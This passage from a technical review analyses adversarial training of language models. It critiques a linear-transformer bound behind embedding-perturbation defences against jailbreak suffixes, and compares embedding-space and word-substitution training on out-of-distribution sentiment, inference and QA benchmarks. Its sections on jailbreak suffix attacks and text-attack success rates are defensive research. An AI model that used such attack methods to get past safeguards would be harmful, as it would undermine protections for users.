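| 1 | 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.18 | 3.50 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.82 |
| very large | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Under the weak attack, every increase in the radius lowers the bound and raises the risk. The attacker could change the original model's answer by only about 20%, and shrinking the answers does more harm than that. Under the strong attack, a larger radius helps, but the risk only falls towards 0.5, the risk of a model that ignores the prompt and always answers zero. With more input dimensions, partial shrinkage can be the best response to some attacks. The example therefore shows that we can't use the theorem to tell when perturbing embeddings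 helps, but it doesn't show that perturbing them is useless.

A related problem is that the constant at the end of the bound equals $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ in the detailed version, which is twice the risk of always answering zero. The bound cannot fall below this constant however large the radius is, so the theorem never shows that the trained model beats one that ignores its prompt. This is because of how the proof handles the squared error, which it splits into four terms. One of them is negative and reduces the error when predictions agree with the correct labels. Fu and Wang drop this term, so the bound is still valid but doesn't account for that agreement.

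Because the theorem relies on the surrogate, it also describes a different model from the one that exact adversarial training would produce. In the one-number model, minimising the exact worst-case loss would leave $g$ at 1 for any radius below about 1.25 and cut it to 0 for any larger radius, whereas minimising the surrogate shrinks $g$ gradually as the radius grows from 0.

### Embeddings that outgrow the perturbation

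The bound falls with the radius only if the embedding matrix $W^E$ stays fixed, but training can change it. The proof of the optimal solution treats a term that contains $W^E$ as a constant. In the one-number model, the lowest surrogate loss for a given $s$ is $2\epsilon^2/(s^2+\epsilon^2)$. At a radius of 1, this is 1.0 when $s$ is 1 and 0.02 when $s$ is 10. In the second case, $g$ is back to 0.99 and the perturbation has almost no effect. Larger embeddings always lower the loss, so no finite embedding minimises it, and the same holds in many dimensions.

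Miyato and colleagues rescaled their embeddings to prevent this. Without such a constraint, Fu and Wang's solution gives the best attention weights for a fixed embedding matrix, not the result of training the weights and embeddings together. The effect is probably small when chatbots are fine-tuned. Fu and Wang trained their chatbots for only 60 updates, and under ER-CAT the average singular value changed by less than 2%.

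### The size of the radius

Fu and Wang used a radius of 0.05 in their chatbot experiments. The radius enters the bound as its fourth power, so if every singular value is 1, the perturbations raise the denominator only from 1 to 1.00000625. The radius affects the bound noticeably only when the smallest singular value is comparably small. With singular values of 1 and 0.05, the perturbations double the denominator and cut $\sum\sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4)$ from about 160,000 to 80,000. A bound of that size is too large to be useful, because always answering zero has a risk of 1 when the input has two coordinates with variance 1.

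The hidden constants limit this check. Before simplification, the denominator is

$$\big(\sigma_{\min}(\Gamma_N\Lambda)\,\sigma_{\min}^2+\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\epsilon^2\big)^2$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(\Gamma_N\Lambda)$ is the smallest singular value of $\Gamma_N\Lambda$. If the input coordinates are independent with variance 1 and the prompt is long, that value is about 1 and the trace equals the number of input dimensions. With $\sigma_{\min}=1$, a radius of 0.05 then raises the denominator by 0.5% in one dimension but quadruples it in 400. One-hot token vectors have as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, but they don't follow the normal distribution that the theorem assumes. The formula therefore can't tell us whether 0.05 is a large or a small radius for a chatbot.

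Fu and Wang also varied the radius between 0 and 0.1 on two chatbots. On Vicuna, a larger radius quickly reduced the quality of the CAT model's replies to ordinary instructions. This resembles the linear model's shrinking answers, but only by analogy.

### Evening out the singular values

ER-CAT's penalty on unequal singular values comes directly from the bound. Large singular values increase the numerator and a small $\sigma_{\min}$ reduces the denominator, so the bound is lower when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. The penalty measures their spread:

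$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^d(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is 0 for two singular values of 1, and $1.62\beta$ for 1.9 and 0.1, which have the same average. At a radius of $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\sum\sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4)$ is 2 for the first pair and about 123,000 for the second.

Most of that difference comes from the way the proof works. Suppose there are no perturbations and the inputs and embeddings both have two dimensions. The attention weights can then undo any invertible embedding matrix exactly, so the even and uneven matrices lead to the same predictions and risk. The formula still gives 2 for the even matrix and about 130,000 for the uneven one, because it divides the largest singular values by the smallest, although they belong to different directions.

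Perturbations do have a real effect, but a much smaller one. With independent input coordinates of variance 1 and a long prompt, training at a radius of 0.05 multiplies the model's response by 0.67 in the weakly embedded direction, whose singular value is 0.1, and by more than 0.99 in directions whose singular value is 1 or 1.9. Evening out the singular values keeps training from suppressing the weakly embedded direction. Whether that makes the model more robust depends on whether the direction helps the model or the attacker more.

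In the chatbots, the penalty brought the singular values closer together, though Fu and Wang think the change may have been too small. ER-CAT's mixed results against plain CAT don't show whether the reasoning is right.

### From a linear model to chatbots

The theorem's test attack can move inputs by any small amount, whereas swapping one token for another moves a one-hot vector by a fixed distance of $\sqrt2$, because one entry changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. A ball of radius $\sqrt2$ around the original vector contains every possible swap, so a useful guarantee for that ball would cover them all. This difference therefore matters less than two others. The attack alters existing examples, while a jailbreak suffix adds new tokens. The attack also aims only to make a number wrong, while a jailbreak seeks a particular harmful reply.

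There is some evidence that linear models of this kind can predict how chatbots behave. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, analysed a version without an embedding matrix, in which the adversary perturbs the inputs in training as well as testing. Their bound depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of perturbed examples in testing and training. Training on short suffixes should therefore protect against much longer ones. They trained five chatbots on adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. The success rate of the attack used in training rose with this ratio on all five chatbots, with correlations above 0.7. For attacks not used in training, the pattern appeared on only some of the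 chatbots.

The earlier analysis reaches a solution with the same ridge-like form. When the embedding matrix is the identity, the two solutions differ only in the size of the penalty and the length of the prompt. In these models, perturbing embeddings has no robustness advantage over perturbing inputs, but in real language models it is faster.

Larger nonlinear models may not solve the task in the way a linear layer does. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reports experiments in which attackers altered the prompt to force chosen answers from both linear transformers and GPT-2-architecture transformers. Adversarial training made these attacks harder. But attacks on one larger transformer often failed on another with the same architecture and a different random initialisation. This suggests that the two had learned different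 methods for the same task, so a formula for one method may not describe both models.

### Later theory

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Fu and Wang's analysis to explain why embedding perturbations help, but does not test it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves a stronger result for a related problem. The model has several linear layers and must sort points into two classes, each with a normal distribution. The attacker changes only the query, not the examples in the prompt. With enough layers, training tasks and examples, the adversarially trained model's error under attack approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. A model with ordinary training can't reach that error, even with unlimited data.

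The best classifier under attack again has a ridge-like form, with weights $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the features for the positive class, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix and $\tau$ grows with the attack radius. Suppose two independent features have means of 1 and 0.5 and variances of 1 and 0.01. Without an attack, the best weights are 1 and 50, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the second feature, which varies less. An attack of radius 0.7 could flip the sign of that feature's mean, and the best weights become about 0.5 each.

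Shrinkage helps here because classification depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. In regression, shrinking all the weights together makes the answer too small. Kumano's result therefore supports the ridge-like solution in a setting where uniform shrinkage doesn't change the predicted class, although accuracy on unaltered queries can still fall. The setting has no embedding matrix, so the result can't show whether perturbing embeddings protects against changes to the input.

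None of these results shows that perturbing embeddings improves accuracy on data from a new source. Fu and Wang draw their training and test prompts from the same distribution and change the test prompts only through the attack. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) bounds a linear transformer's risk when the distribution of tasks shifts, but it doesn't perturb embeddings in training.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), an earlier analysis of the same kind of model, finds that after ordinary training the model performs well on new tasks but does not fully adapt to a change in the input distribution, because its weights depend on the variance of the training inputs. In the one-number model, if the variance rises from 1 to 1.25, the ordinarily trained model's answers are 25% too large, while those of an adversarially trained model with $g=0.8$ happen to be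 exactly right. If the variance falls to 0.8, the answers are 20% too small after ordinary training and 36% too small after adversarial training.

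## A direct comparison on sentiment data

No theorem covers data from a new source, so the case for embedding perturbations depends on experiments. Altinisik and colleagues compared embedding-space and input-space perturbations directly on sentiment classification, in a study they posted in 2022 and published in July 2023. They trained the same model with each kind of perturbation and tested every version on unfamiliar data.

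### Eight versions of one classifier

Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two collections of film reviews. IMDB reviews are long, while those in MR, which come from Rotten Tomatoes, are mostly about a sentence each. For each collection, they trained a standard classifier and seven others. They trained two of the seven with extra text altered without an adversary (SSMBA and back-translation), and three with word substitutions chosen to fool the classifier (A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack). For the last two, PGD-AT and LDS, they perturbed token embeddings in three gradient steps, with the perturbation limited to a norm of 0.003. PGD-AT uses the correct label, and LDS penalises any change in the prediction. The other five methods kept the settings from their original papers.

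The table shows in-distribution and OOD accuracy in per cent. The in-distribution test set consists of held-out reviews from the training collection, and the OOD test set consists of Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses.

| Family | Training | IMDB to IMDB | IMDB to Yelp | MR to MR | MR to Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | standard | 93.49 | 91.24 | 85.27 | 87.06 |
| augmentation | SSMBA | 93.49 | 91.17 | 85.24 | 87.72 |
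| augmentation | back-translation | 93.44 | 91.50 | 84.96 | 87.77 |
| input space | A2T | 92.59 | 89.97 | 83.58 | 83.62 |
| input space | A2T-MLM | 92.70 | 89.15 | 83.90 | 81.79 |
| input space | BERT-Attack | 92.63 | 90.04 | 84.61 | 80.41 |
| embedding space | LDS | 93.24 | 92.09 | 86.49 | 81.80 |
| embedding space | PGD-AT | 93.80 | 92.11 | 86.59 | 88.16 |

PGD-AT is the only method that beat standard training in all four columns. It raised accuracy on Yelp by 0.87 points after training on IMDB and by 1.10 points after training on MR. If the Yelp test set had 38,000 reviews, as in Yoo and Qi's experiments, those gains mean about 330 and 420 fewer mistakes.

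All three input-space methods lowered accuracy in every column. The losses were largest for models trained on MR's short reviews and tested on Yelp's longer ones, where BERT-Attack training reduced accuracy by 6.65 points.

LDS gave mixed results. After training on IMDB, it nearly matched PGD-AT on Yelp, with 92.09%. After training on MR, it was almost as accurate as PGD-AT on film reviews but scored only 81.80% on Yelp, 5.26 points below the standard model. LDS and PGD-AT perturb the same vectors, with the same radius and number of steps, so perturbing embeddings is not enough by itself to improve OOD accuracy.

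Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training with embedding perturbations "significantly improves generalization". Their PGD-AT results support this conclusion, but LDS lowered accuracy in two of the four columns.

### Better on Yelp, or better everywhere?

A classifier that gets better at recognising sentiment in general will make fewer mistakes on both Yelp and film reviews. We can therefore credit a method with helping under distribution shift only if its gain on Yelp is larger than we would expect from its in-distribution gain on film reviews.

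In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) varied model size, the amount of training data and the length of training. On all the sentiment datasets they tested, OOD accuracy rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy, and a one-point gain in in-distribution accuracy usually came with a gain of less than one point in OOD accuracy.

When trained on MR, PGD-AT gained 1.32 points on MR and 1.10 on Yelp, and the number of errors fell by 9.0% and 8.5% respectively. A generally better classifier would produce similar gains on both datasets, so these results are no evidence of a benefit specific to the shift.

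The IMDB result is more favourable to PGD-AT, which gained 0.31 points on IMDB and 0.87 on Yelp, reducing errors by 4.8% and 9.9% respectively. The extra 0.56 points on Yelp are the only evidence of a shift-specific benefit from PGD-AT in the two experiments.

Back-translation does better by the same test when the training data is MR. It lowered accuracy on MR by 0.31 points but raised it on Yelp by 0.71, a difference of 1.02 points in favour of the unfamiliar data. SSMBA shows a similar pattern, with a difference of 0.69 points. Neither method searches for changes that harm the model's predictions, so training on more varied text might be enough to produce a benefit of this size.

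Yelp is also a fairly easy test. The standard classifier trained on IMDB lost only 2.25 points on Yelp, and the one trained on MR was 1.79 points more accurate on Yelp than on MR. Longer reviews probably contain more clues to the writer's opinion. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern after training T5-large, another pretrained language model, on Amazon product reviews. Its accuracy was 90.9% on Amazon and 89.3% on Yelp, but 47.4% on DynaSent, a collection of sentences selected or written to be difficult. They left Yelp out of their benchmark for OOD accuracy.

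Yelp reviews differ from film reviews in content. Yuan and colleagues averaged the sentence vectors for each dataset and measured the cosine similarity between the averages, on a scale where 100 means the same direction. IMDB and Yelp scored 40, while IMDB and SST, another set of short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, scored 85. SST and Yelp scored 19. Despite this difference, the shift from film reviews to Yelp lowers a standard classifier's performance only slightly, so a training method has little lost performance to recover.

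### Attacks and training time

Altinisik and colleagues attacked every classifier with four word-substitution programs, TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO. BAE hides parts of a text and fills the gaps with words predicted by BERT. PSO swaps words that share basic units of meaning in a dictionary, and searches for the best combination of swaps by moving a population of altered texts towards the most successful ones. The table gives the average success rate over the four attacks, in per cent, and the time for four passes through the training data, in minutes.

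| Training | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Time, IMDB | Time, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 63.8 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 38.2 |
| SSMBA | 61.0 | 60.3 | 112.8 | 46.4 |
| back-translation | 41.6 | 56.5 | 210.5 | 66.0 |
| A2T | 59.5 | 56.1 | 1,600.5 | 448.5 |
| A2T-MLM | 49.2 | 57.2 | 1,494.3 | 504.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 52.6 | 56.1 | 1,495.2 | 461.5 |
| LDS | 71.4 | 61.5 | 163.4 | 64.2 |
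| PGD-AT | 66.2 | 60.5 | 158.2 | 69.0 |

The ranking by robustness to attack is almost the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. The input-space methods made the classifier harder to attack on both IMDB and MR. PGD-AT, the most accurate method, made it slightly easier to attack on IMDB and slightly harder on MR.

PGD-AT's effect differed widely between attacks, which isn't visible in the averages. On IMDB, it cut the success rate of the A2T attack from 59.5% to 43.0%, but TextFooler's rate rose from 80.6% to 94.7% and PSO's from 46.4% to 66.2%. On both IMDB and MR, PGD-AT lowered A2T's success rate more than training on A2T's own examples did. Excluding A2T, the average attack success rate against PGD-AT is 74.0% on IMDB and 73.8% on MR, compared with 65.3% and 71.3% against the standard classifier.

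The exception has at least two plausible explanations. A2T changes few words and allows only close synonyms, so its edits may stay nearer to the region that PGD-AT trains on. A2T also uses the loss gradient to decide which words to replace, and embedding-space training flattens the loss around each text, which may make the gradient less useful for choosing words. In that case the classifier would still have the same weaknesses, but the attack would be worse at finding them. TextFooler ranks words by the effect of deleting them, so a less informative gradient wouldn't hinder it.

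*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a common diagnosis that embedding perturbations do not resemble real text attacks. The rise in TextFooler's and PSO's success rates fits this diagnosis.

The main advantage of PGD-AT over input-space training is speed. A2T took almost 27 hours on IMDB, ten times as long as PGD-AT, and spent most of that time searching for replacement words. An A2T attack takes about six seconds per review, so finding 4,000 altered reviews before each of three training passes takes at least 20 hours, and failed attacks add to that.

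Altinisik and colleagues describe the embedding methods as about 1.5 times slower than standard training, but their measured times are 1.7 to 2.1 times those of standard training. Even these times are shorter than expected, because three gradient steps followed by a clean and a perturbed loss need about five forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Fixed overhead such as data loading may explain part of the discrepancy.

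### The same methods in an earlier study

Yoo and Qi had already trained BERT on IMDB and MR and tested it on Yelp, with three runs for each model. They did not perturb embeddings, so their study can't confirm the PGD-AT result. But they tested four of the other methods, and their results show how well such small differences replicate. The table gives the change in Yelp accuracy, in percentage points, relative to each team's own standard BERT.

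| Training | From IMDB: Yoo and Qi | From IMDB: Altinisik and colleagues | From MR: Yoo and Qi | From MR: Altinisik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSMBA | −0.54 | −0.07 | −1.11 | +0.66 |
| back-translation | −0.40 | +0.26 | −1.14 | +0.71 |
| A2T | +0.37 | −1.27 | −2.15 | −3.44 |
| A2T-MLM | −1.46 | −2.09 | −5.28 | −5.27 |

The two studies disagree on the direction of the change in four of the eight comparisons. The large loss from A2T-MLM after training on MR is almost identical in both, so it is probably real. The studies typically differ by about one percentage point, which is also the size of PGD-AT's gains on Yelp. The apparent benefit of augmentation after training on MR is absent from Yoo and Qi's results.

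The standard classifiers also differ between the studies. Yoo and Qi's standard BERT scored 92.13% on Yelp after training on IMDB and 90.60% after training on MR. Both scores are higher than those for PGD-AT in the later study, though the first by only 0.02 points. Different training settings may explain this, and a fair test of PGD-AT has to use a baseline trained the same way. But because the later study's baseline is 3.5 points lower than Yoo and Qi's, better settings might have produced the same improvement without any perturbations.

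A2T also seems to have worked less well in Altinisik and colleagues' study than in Yoo and Qi's earlier one. In Yoo and Qi's tests on IMDB, training on A2T examples cut the success rate of the A2T attack from 42.9% to 12.7% and that of TextFooler from 85.0% to 66.0%. In the later study, the success rate of A2T fell from 59.5% to 51.1%, while that of TextFooler rose from 80.6% to 86.5%. The later comparison may therefore understate the robustness and accuracy that input-space training can achieve.

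Switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised Yelp accuracy more than any of these training methods did. In Yoo and Qi's experiments, standard RoBERTa beat standard BERT on Yelp by 1.96 points after training on IMDB and by 2.82 points after training on MR. Adding A2T to RoBERTa changed its Yelp accuracy by only 0.32 and 0.03 points, respectively.

A year later, the same group compared defences on IMDB, Yelp and AG News in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024). They trained and tested on the same source each time, so the results check only the in-distribution gains. FreeLB++ raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.3 points on IMDB and 0.9 on AG News, in line with its gains for BERT. But on Yelp it lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 95.6% for BERT and from 97.9% to 97.0% for RoBERTa, so embedding perturbations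 don't always help even in distribution.

### Which BERT, and how many runs?

The limitations section of the 2023 study calls the model "BERT-small". That name usually means a 4-layer model with 29 million parameters from *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019). BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. However, in its results on individual neurons, which it offers as an explanation of the accuracy gains, the study labels the standard model BERT with a subscript B, a common abbreviation for BERT-base.

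The accuracy also suggests that the classifier was the larger model. It scored 93.49% on IMDB, and a model with about a quarter of BERT-base's parameters would be unlikely to beat the 92.2% that BERT-base scored in the 2024 comparison by Altinisik and colleagues. "Small" may have meant BERT-base as opposed to BERT-large. Either way, the model dates from 2018 or 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how today's generative models would respond.

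The study reports no spread over random seeds, which determine the order of the training data and the starting values of the classifier's new layer. This omission matters because the gains are small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on the paraphrase task MRPC produced test accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.80 points. The difference between two such runs that differ only in seed has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

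Most of that variation came from the limited size of the test set. With unlimited test examples, the estimated standard deviation is only 0.21 points. PGD-AT's gains on the large Yelp test set therefore look fairly secure, but its gain on MR looks weak. Yoo and Qi's MR test set had about 1,000 reviews, so the 1.32-point gain amounts to about 13 reviews.

Runs can diverge much more on unfamiliar data, however. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI. In-distribution accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on HANS examples that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". HANS is designed to expose a particular shortcut, so Yelp accuracy probably varies far less. But a model can do well on film reviews for reasons that only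 sometimes carry over to Yelp. LDS's drop to 81.80% could therefore be a real effect of the method or one bad run, and repeating the experiment with several seeds would help show which.

### Unequal perturbations

The comparison changes the size of the perturbation as well as the space. PGD-AT's radius of 0.003 is a fiftieth of the smallest radius that FreeLB used on most GLUE tasks. If the limit applied to each token separately, the perturbation of a 512-token review could reach a norm of about 0.07, which is still less than half of that FreeLB radius. A2T may replace up to a tenth of the words in a review. Smaller changes in either space are less likely to harm accuracy and less likely to protect against word swaps, and the results match both predictions.

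Methods that make large changes in embedding space can help separate the two explanations. ASCC and the Dirichlet method perturb embeddings, but they allow changes large enough to reach a word's synonyms. In the 2024 comparison, BERT's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews was 92.2% with standard training, 90.0% with the Dirichlet method and 88.5% with ASCC. Both methods reduced accuracy by at least as much as the word swaps did in the 2023 study. The methods differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that how far a perturbation reaches matters more for accuracy than the space in which a method computes it.

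Large text changes can also make the training labels wrong. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses from input-space training to this problem, since a word swap may change a review's sentiment while the review keeps its old label. If a quarter of the swaps changed the sentiment in a training set of 20,000 original and 4,000 altered reviews, 1,000 of the 24,000 labels, or about 4%, would be wrong. An embedding perturbation with a norm of 0.003 has almost no risk of making a label wrong.

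Yoo and Qi likewise suspect that substitutes from a masked language model often change the meaning. This would explain why A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack, which both use such a model, lost more accuracy than A2T when trained on MR and tested on Yelp. It doesn't explain why A2T had the lowest in-distribution accuracy of the three on both collections. One test would be to have people relabel a sample of the altered reviews, then train on the corrected labels. If accuracy recovered, the cause would be poor substitutes rather than perturbing text in general.

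## Tests across other tasks, genres and languages

The shift from film reviews to Yelp reviews is mild. Other teams have tested embedding perturbations on shifts between kinds of speech and writing, from Wikipedia to biomedical articles, and from English to sixteen other languages. Several of these teams did not perturb the text itself, so they compared perturbed embeddings only with ordinary training.

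### Eight shifts with BERT

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, trained BERT-base on one data source and tested it on another, for eight pairs of sources. For adversarial training, they perturbed the token embeddings with three PGD steps, limiting the norm of the perturbation to 1.0 in one version and each entry to 0.001 in the other. The experiments accompany theorems that link resistance to small perturbations with accuracy on slightly shifted data.

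Despite the thousandfold difference between those limits, the two versions probably made perturbations of similar size. BERT-base uses 768 numbers per token, so changing every number in a 128-token text by 0.001 gives a perturbation with a norm of 0.31. The norm-limited version had a step size of 0.1. Three steps of that size from zero would give a norm of at most 0.3, so the limit of 1.0 may never have applied.

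Four of the shifts use STS-B, a dataset in which models rate how similar two sentences are. For these, the table gives the correlation between the model's ratings and people's, multiplied by 100. The other rows give percentage accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Standard | Norm limit | Per-entry limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image captions | video captions | 89.52 | 90.61 | 90.09 |
| video captions | image captions | 84.12 | 83.63 | 83.11 |
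| news headlines | news sentences | 62.07 | 64.48 | 67.67 |
| news sentences | news headlines | 75.58 | 75.27 | 76.12 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 90.06 | 91.50 | 91.32 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 87.00 | 88.53 | 88.07 |
| MNLI, telephone calls | MNLI, letters | 82.45 | 83.76 | 84.07 |
| MNLI, telephone calls | MNLI, face-to-face talk | 81.56 | 83.59 | 83.59 |

The norm-limited version beat standard training on six of the eight shifts, and the per-entry version beat it on seven. Both did worse than standard training on the shift from video captions to image captions.

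The MNLI results are the best evidence of a benefit specific to distribution shift. Accuracy on held-out telephone calls hardly changed, going from 83.01% to 83.16% with the norm limit and to 82.90% with the per-entry limit, while accuracy on the other two genres rose by 1.3 to 2.0 points. The norm-limited version also raised IMDB accuracy by 1.44 points and left SST-2 accuracy unchanged at 93.57%. However, MNLI has only about 2,000 test pairs per genre, so a two-point gain is about 40 pairs, and Yi and colleagues do not report the spread between runs.

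They prefer to judge the methods by the gap between in-distribution and OOD scores, to remove any general benefit of adversarial training. By that measure, the per-entry version did best on all eight shifts. But the gap can also narrow because the in-distribution score falls. From video captions to image captions, it narrowed from 14.43 to 13.54 because the in-distribution score dropped by almost two points while the OOD score dropped by one. The in-distribution correlations on STS-B, all above 95, are also unusually high for BERT. If they come from pairs the model saw in training, the gap partly measures memorisation. The raw OOD scores are safer to rely on, and they favour perturbing embeddings on most of the shifts.

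### Random noise and worst-case noise

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, also trained BERT-base on SST-2 and tested it on IMDB. They used the smoothness penalty instead of the labelled loss. They trained some models on the worst perturbation a gradient search could find, and others on random noise of the same length, 0.001 per token.

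They also trained on SQuAD 2.0, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on BioASQ, which has questions about biomedical articles. The question-answering columns below give F1, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between the predicted and correct answers. Jensen–Shannon divergence is an alternative to KL divergence for comparing predictions.

| Training | SQuAD 2.0 | BioASQ | SST-2 | IMDB |
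|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 76.5 | 57.1 | 92.3 | 87.7 |
| random noise, KL | 77.6 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 88.7 |
| random noise, Jensen–Shannon | 77.5 | 58.3 | 93.5 | 88.3 |
| worst-case noise, KL | 78.9 | 60.1 | 93.1 | 86.7 |
| worst-case noise, Jensen–Shannon | 79.3 | 61.8 | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| standard, BERT-large | 81.8 | 63.5 | 93.5 | 88.3 |

Random noise improved both OOD scores with all three divergences. Worst-case noise helped more on BioASQ, but on IMDB it beat standard training with only one of them.

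In Yi and colleagues' experiment, worst-case noise with KL failed in a similar way to LDS, a nearly identical method in the comparison by Altinisik and colleagues. It raised accuracy by 0.8 points on SST-2 but lowered it by 1.0 on IMDB, while LDS raised accuracy on MR but lowered it by 5.3 points on Yelp. In both experiments, the models were trained on short extracts from Rotten Tomatoes and lost accuracy on full-length reviews. Perturbations computed from the label instead of the clean prediction improved accuracy on those reviews, by 1.4 points on IMDB and 1.1 on Yelp. These results make it less likely that LDS's drop was just one bad run. They also suggest that the choice between the label and the clean prediction matters when the test texts are much longer than the training texts.

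Cheng and colleagues conclude that the choice of divergence is important, but their own mathematics gives a reason for doubt. When a small perturbation changes the probability $p_i$ of each label by $\Delta p_i$, any divergence in the family they study is approximately

$$D\approx\frac{g''(1)}{2}\sum_i\frac{(\Delta p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

where $g$ is the function that defines the divergence. Only the constant $g''(1)$ differs between divergences, and it is 1 for KL and 1/4 for Jensen–Shannon. If a prediction moves from 50% to 51%, the KL divergence is 0.0002 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence 0.00005. At this tiny radius, replacing KL with Jensen–Shannon should therefore be much like dividing the penalty's weight by four. Cheng and colleagues tried weights of 1, 4 and 10 for both. The 1.6-point difference on IMDB could come from the weight they selected, or from chance.

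The BioASQ gains could arise because the model declines to answer less often, rather than because it understands biomedical text better. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions with no answer in the passage, while every question in the version of BioASQ used here has an answer. The results for a third kind of penalty, which limits the model's sensitivity in all directions at once, fit this explanation. This penalty lowered F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 76.5 to 74.2 and raised it on BioASQ from 57.1 to 60.8.

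Worst-case noise had its clearest advantage on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shared words. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.7% with worst-case noise and the KL penalty, compared with 59.9% for random noise. However, McCoy and colleagues found that HANS scores can vary widely between training runs.

The size of the differences between studies is also a reason for caution. Standard BERT-base, trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB, scored 90.06% in Yi and colleagues' experiments and 87.7% in Cheng and colleagues'. That gap of about 2.4 points is larger than the effect of any perturbation on this shift in either study.

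### Harder shifts

Yuan and colleagues built BOSS, a benchmark with five tasks, each with one large training dataset and three OOD test sets. To make the test sets difficult, they discarded candidates that resembled the training dataset, then favoured those on which an ordinarily trained model lost the most accuracy.

They tested FreeLB on all five tasks. The table shows the change from ordinary fine-tuning, in points.

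| Task and training source | In-distribution | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| sentiment, Amazon reviews | +0.45 | DynaSent +0.56, SemEval −2.02, SST +1.50 |
| toxic comments, Civil Comments | −1.52 | AdvCivil +6.08, Implicit Hate −1.55, ToxiGen −0.85 |
| inference, MNLI | +0.43 | ANLI −0.06, ContractNLI +3.88, WANLI +0.26 |
| finding names, Few-NERD | +0.19 | CoNLL −2.44, E-NER +2.83, WNUT +2.32 |
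| question answering, SQuAD | +0.37 | AdversarialQA −0.12, NewsQA +1.26, SearchQA +2.10 |

FreeLB improved nine of the fifteen OOD scores and raised the average over all fifteen by 0.9 points. No other method that Yuan and colleagues tried did as well. They still concluded that ordinary fine-tuning remains a strong baseline and that no method was reliable across the test sets of a single task.

The largest gain is on AdvCivil, which Yuan and colleagues made by running text attacks on comments from the training source. That gain therefore mostly reflects robustness to attack and is not good evidence about unfamiliar sources. Yuan and colleagues also found that models with higher accuracy on Civil Comments tended to have lower accuracy on AdvCivil, and FreeLB's results follow that pattern. Without AdvCivil, the average gain is 0.5 points.

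The toxicity baseline is uncertain too. It scores 57.47% on AdvCivil in one table and 50.67% in another that is supposed to repeat the same results. If these are two runs of the same method, they differ by more than FreeLB's gain.

Three of the other test sets contain examples that people wrote to fool a model. These examples were the hardest for the models tested, and perturbing embeddings with FreeLB barely changed the scores: +0.56 points on DynaSent (only part of which was written this way), −0.06 on ANLI and −0.12 on AdversarialQA. Accuracy on ANLI stayed at 36%, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

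FreeLB helped more on text from specialised sources, such as contracts (ContractNLI), legal filings (E-NER) and news articles (NewsQA). Better in-distribution performance may explain some of this. On question answering, Yuan and colleagues found that OOD scores rise slowely at first as in-distribution scores improve, then much faster past a turning point. A gain of 0.37 points on SQuAD might therefore produce gains of one or two points on OOD datasets. For natural language inference, the relationship is V-shaped, with OOD accuracy falling before it rises, so an in-distribution gain could come with either lower or higher OOD accuracy.

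### Changing the text instead

BOSS also includes a text method, Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words at random. On sentiment, EDA raised accuracy on SST by 0.7 points but lowered it on DynaSent and SemEval by 1.0 and 1.9 points. On natural language inference, it lowered accuracy on MNLI from 89.4% to 65.6%. Deleting or moving a word can change whether one sentence follows from another, so many of the altered training examples probably had the wrong label.

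EDA raised accuracy on ContractNLI from 37.1% to 46.3%, but this is probably not a real improvement. A three-billion-parameter T5 model with no training on the task also scored 46.3%, although it scored close to chance on MNLI. Both models may simply have given the most common answer to nearly every contract question. EDA's toxicity scores match the baseline to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, so they can't be used to judge the method.

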